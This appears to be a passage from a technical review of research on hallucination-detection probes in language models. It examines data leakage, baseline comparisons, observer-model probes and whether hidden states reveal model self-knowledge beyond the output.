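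The control is less convincing. Its formula computes one similarity for each pair of a hallucinated answer and a reference answer, so the result can't identify which of the two is wrong. If the control instead compares each answer with the reference, the reference answer matches itself perfectly and the control succeeds by construction. Either way, it uses the reference, which no detector has in practice. A fairer control would be a text classifier trained on some questions and tested on others, without access to the references.

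The single-layer probe's AUC of 0.54 on HaluEval is also hard to reconcile with the 0.998 that a very similar probe achieved in the other study. *PARALLAX* describes prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, while the other study showed the model one answer at a time, which may explain the gap. *PARALLAX* also gives DRIFT's AUC on HaluEval as 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in different places, so its exact figures should be treated with caution.

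On HaluBench, both kinds of supervised probe averaged an AUC of 0.88 across the twelve models tested. The paper treats this as a real signal because it describes the answers as freely generated. But in its results table, the wording control has an AUC of 0.77 on this dataset, not the 0.50 stated elsewhere in the paper, so wording may explain part of the probes' success. All twelve models also appear to have been given the same 500 labelled answers, which they cannot all have generated.

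The paper describes RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark on which all 22 methods have AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, but its table shows two outside that range, at 0.39 and 0.78. The test set is only a fifth of 500 responses, about 31 with one label and 69 with the other. With so few responses, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the test could easily miss a weak signal.

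Another reason not to treat 0.57 as a ceiling is that Llama 3.3 70B was processing other models' text, since RAGTruth's responses come from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's hidden states, and it scored above 0.6 within each of the benchmark's tasks. Descriptions of responses as "freely generated" should therefore also state whether the model under test generated them.

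### Copies in the training and test sets

A probe can also score well by memorizing its training examples if the test set contains copies of them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tested linear probes on a synthetic dataset of statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, and they scored between 0.998 and 1.000. The dataset has 200 true statements but draws on only 78 facts, so at least 122 of them repeat a fact. The study split the data at random within each class, so many of these repeats must have appeared in both the training and test sets. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the probes would work on new facts.

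Sampling several answers per question creates the same risk, though less obviously. In Servedio and colleagues' data, Llama 2 7B answered one question with both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Guinevere was married to Arthur". A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set, with the same label. Servedio and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by holding out all the questions from one quiz website at a time.

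Sharing a question between the training and test sets can lower the AUC as well as raise it. HaluEval and TruthfulQA supply one right and one wrong answer to each question, and the random split can separate them. If the right answer is in the training set, a probe that has learned to associate the question with correctness will tend to score the wrong answer in the test set too high, which lowers the AUC. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents both distortions. Questions that share a passage also have to stay on the same side, as they did when Chen and colleagues set aside validation data.

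## Does a probe find anything that the output does not show?

In an ordinary language model, the weights and the preceding tokens determine every hidden state, so anyone with the model can recompute the hidden states from the prompt and answer. A probe can still add the result of the model's own processing, which draws on facts stored in the weights and which a simpler classifier may be unable to reproduce. The practical question is whether hidden states improve a detector that already makes good use of the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and repeated samples.

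A probe with a high AUC may still catch only the errors that a detector based on the output also catches. If the probe beats a simple score such as token probability or P(True), the reason may be that it learned from labelled examples, which such scores usually do not. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that this difference in training matters. Their probes had beaten the models' own answers, but when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third.

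### Adding hidden states to everything else

The comparison is fairer if the output-side detector learns from the same labels as the probe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for two cybersecurity tasks. One is multiple choice. In the other, a recall task, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue identifier. An answer to the recall task is wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist.

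They trained five logistic regressions, each on one kind of output-side information:

- the identifiers or the answer letter that the model gave;
- surface features, such as length;
- the text of the answer or of the chosen option;
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence on the recall task;
- the prompt.

Another logistic regression combined the five scores into one. They then trained a second version of it that also received the score of a probe on the hidden states, and measured

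$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(\text{output side} + \text{probe}) - \text{AUC}(\text{output side})$$

| Task and model | Output side | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
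| The same, with Llama's full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The confidence intervals for all five gains exclude zero. Llama usually explains its choice, typically in almost 900 characters, but the original baseline included only the text of the option it picked. The last row corrects this by adding the explanation to the baseline, which cut the gain by about a third.

The probe is much better on recall than on multiple choice, but it adds far less to the baseline on recall, partly because the baseline's AUC is already 0.989 and even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. By the formula for combining two independent signals with normally distributed scores, a signal with an AUC of 0.70 would raise a baseline of 0.75 to 0.80 but a baseline of 0.99 only to 0.991. By the same formula, each of the five gains in the table is what an independent signal with an AUC between 0.68 and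 0.71 would add. These estimates are rough, because scores are unlikely to be normally distributed when the AUC is this close to 1, and the interval for Qwen's gain on recall would allow anything from 0.62 to 0.76. But the gains of 0.002 and 0.060 may well reflect similar amounts of new information.

The other reason is overlap between the probe and the baseline. The same formula predicts that Qwen's recall probe would have raised the AUC to 0.997 if it had been independent of the baseline. Most of what it detects is evidently in the output already, probably in the identifier itself. A classifier given only the identifier strings had an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen. Qwen's 693 wrong answers contained only 238 invented identifiers, and the researchers split the training and test sets by prompt, so the same identifier could appear in both. Both the classifier and the probe, which reads the identifier's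 tokens, could therefore have memorised many of the false ones.

Li and colleagues also divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on one group at a time. The output-side AUC fell to 0.81, the probe's was 0.83, and the gain was 0.029, about the same as for Qwen on multiple choice. The labels were different in this version, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that the tiny gains on recall depend heavily on repeated identifiers and may not hold in other tests of recall.

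The gain also depends on how good the baseline is. When the researchers removed the token probabilities, samples and other generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUC fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The combined detector's AUC also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825, so the larger gain came entirely from weakening the baseline. The generation signals alone had an AUC of 0.826, slightly higher than the full baseline's, which reduces the gain to 0.023 over the best output-side detector in the experiment.

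A stronger text classifier might reduce the gain further, since these classifiers used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences. Kirin tested stronger and weaker text-based predictors on logic puzzles, using 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. But a fine-tuned language model using only visible information did about as well as the probe. Only 45 of the responses ended in a wrong answer, so a small difference between the probe and the fine-tuned model could easily go unnoticed.

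### Is token confidence enough?

Most studies compare probes with a single measure of the model's confidence instead of a combined baseline. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* for models that write programs by filling in masked tokens over several steps. They had the models attempt each problem several times and compared only attempts at the same problem. Their difference-of-means probe used hidden states averaged over the whole program.

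For DiffuCoder-7B, the within-question AUC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for a confidence score based on the entropy of the model's token predictions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the AUC was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the probability of the program. The researchers picked the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe. They conclude that the probe has no consistent advantage, though the DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 problems.

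DiffuCoder's probe does more than recognise sloppy code. In another test, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe distinguished changes that broke the program from similar ones that did not with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69. The researchers did not report how well confidence did on these programs or whether combining it with the probe helped, as it could if the two catch different errors.

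Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did test the combination. They asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and took one greedy answer and five samples per question. An in-advance probe learned to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct. Its rival was the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer. The table gives the change in AUC when they added the probe to the entropy:

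| What the detector had to separate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with a correct answer among the samples, from errors without one | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| The same, with refusals included | +0.30 | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Errors that varied between samples, from errors that the model repeated | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The probe's value depends on which errors the test compares. The probe adds no clear improvement in the last row, where entropy alone had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. This is unsurprising, because a model that gives varied answers usually spreads its probability over several first tokens, while the probe had learned a different distinction. The first row is based on only 33 to 71 errors per model, those with a correct answer among the samples.

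The large gains in the middle row are probably weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The models refused most of the questions, and refusals made up 68% to 92% of the cases without a correct answer. When a model is sure to begin with "I don't know", its entropy at the first token is low, so a refusal can look like a confident answer by that measure. Refusals are obvious from the text of the reply, so a baseline with access to the text, like the one in the cybersecurity experiment, would have removed the probe's advantage on them.

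None of the three rows compares right answers with wrong ones. The closest test, which refusals also affect, covered all questions and separated those with at least one correct answer from the rest. The probe's AUC was higher than entropy's by 0.15 for Llama and 0.11 for Gemma, but both scored 0.88 for Qwen. The tie may be an artefact, because the paper elsewhere gives an AUC of 0.945 for what appears to be the same Qwen probe, and adding the probe to entropy raised the AUC by 0.07.

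### Does the signal have to come from the model that answered?

A probe can also read the hidden states of a different model, an observer, that processes the finished answer. The observer receives only the text, so whatever it detects is available from the output. Observer probes are therefore a strong baseline for testing the claim that the answering model's hidden states contain information the output does not show.

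In Tan and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, probes on large observers did better than a probe on the model's own hidden states, which had an AUC of 0.825. The researchers also combined each observer's probe with the original one:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{observer}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data.

| Observer | Observer alone | Combined with own states | $\lambda$ |
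|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

Adding the model's own states to the 70B observer improves the result by only 0.005, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight for those states was zero. The smaller observers do benefit, but some of that benefit may come from averaging two noisy classifiers.

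The large observers may be able to answer the questions correctly themselves, in which case probes on them are closer to fact-checkers than to detectors of anything in Qwen's internal state. One could test this by asking the 70B model the same questions and flagging every Qwen answer that differs from its own. If this worked as well as the probe, without using hidden states, probing the observer would be an indirect way of looking up its answer. Tan and colleagues did not report such a test.

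Superior knowledge matters less when the observer can read the evidence. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used RAGTruth, where the task is to decide whether a supplied passage supports a response. Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters read the passage, the question and the response, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over the response. A logistic regression trained on these averages for 15,090 human-labelled responses had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 others. This contradicts Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description of RAGTruth as unsolved.

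Some of that AUC comes from pooling responses from six models that hallucinated at very different rates. The best observer's AUC was 0.894 on the pooled responses but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each model. It was 0.811 for responses by GPT-4, whose hidden states are not available to outside researchers. Excluding a model's responses from training changed the AUC by no more than about 0.02. The experiment shows that useful detection does not require the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses, but it did not include probes on those states, so they could still contain additional information.

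Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the response lacked support. The AUC of its verdict was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below that of a probe on the same model. They interpret this gap as information in the hidden state that is missing from the verdict. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same labels had an AUC of 0.864, only 0.03 below the best probe. Averaging the scores of the classifier and the best probe raised the AUC to 0.924, so the two caught partly different errors.

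In one test, a weaker observer did slightly better than the model that wrote the text, which suggests that observers do not succeed only because they are stronger. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins in text by Mistral 7B. With their best classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.242 for the hidden states of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 0.221 for Mistral's own. Random guessing would score 0.005.

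That result is too uncertain to show that the smaller observer is better. The test set contained only 57 such tokens, each classifier was trained once, and two of the five classifier types did better on Mistral's own states. The layers may also have been poorly chosen, since a random set worked about as well or better in a check on SmolLM2. The experiment is better evidence that the answering model has no large advantage in this task.

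### What would count as self-knowledge?

A probe can predict a model's errors from features of the question that any model could pick up, so its success does not by itself show that the model knows when it is wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) defines privileged knowledge as information in a model's internal states that is specific to that model and predicts whether it will be correct. The test is whether a probe on model A's hidden states predicts A's correctness better than a probe on model B's hidden states does, when both models read only the question.

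Agreement between the models can hide the difference. Suppose A and B each answer half of the questions correctly, and are either both right or both wrong on 80% of them. If B's hidden states perfectly reveal which questions B can answer, and nothing else, a probe on them will predict A's correctness with an AUC of 0.80. A perfect probe on A's own states would score 1. On the 20% of questions where only one model is right, the contrast is much starker:

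| Probe | All questions | Questions where only one model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what A can answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows what B can answer | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A probe that measured only general difficulty would score about 0.5 on those questions if the models were equally strong.

If each model's hidden states predicted that model's errors on these questions better than the other model's states did, that would be good evidence of self-knowledge. If A's states were better at predicting both models' errors, A might simply be the more capable model. The test is best run before either model answers, because once B has processed A's answer, it can detect an error by comparing that answer with the correct one, without having any information about A.

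The cybersecurity gains do not meet this standard, because another model's hidden states might have improved the baseline just as much. A probe that beats token confidence doesn't meet it either, because token probabilities come from the answering model and can themselves reflect its self-knowledge. If a probe adds nothing to them, the model's uncertainty may already be visible in its output.

Tan and colleagues found that the model's own states added almost nothing to those of a large observer, which is some evidence against privileged knowledge. But they selected errors that the model repeated every time, and its states probably contain the least information about the mistake in those cases. The result may not apply to errors the model is unsure about.

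Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models on neutral text and used it to transfer a probe from one model to the other. The transferred probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. This is not evidence against privileged knowledge, because the transferred probe still read the receiving model's hidden states. The models may represent their chances of success in similar ways while differing in which questions they can answer.

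Even if a probe finds information that the output does not show, that information might not help the model correct itself. When Miglani and colleagues pushed DiffuCoder's hidden states in the direction their probe associated with correct programs, the share of programs that passed fell from 43% to 39%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 30%. The researchers suggest that a general signal of correctness may be too coarse for repairs, because one program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a different algorithm.
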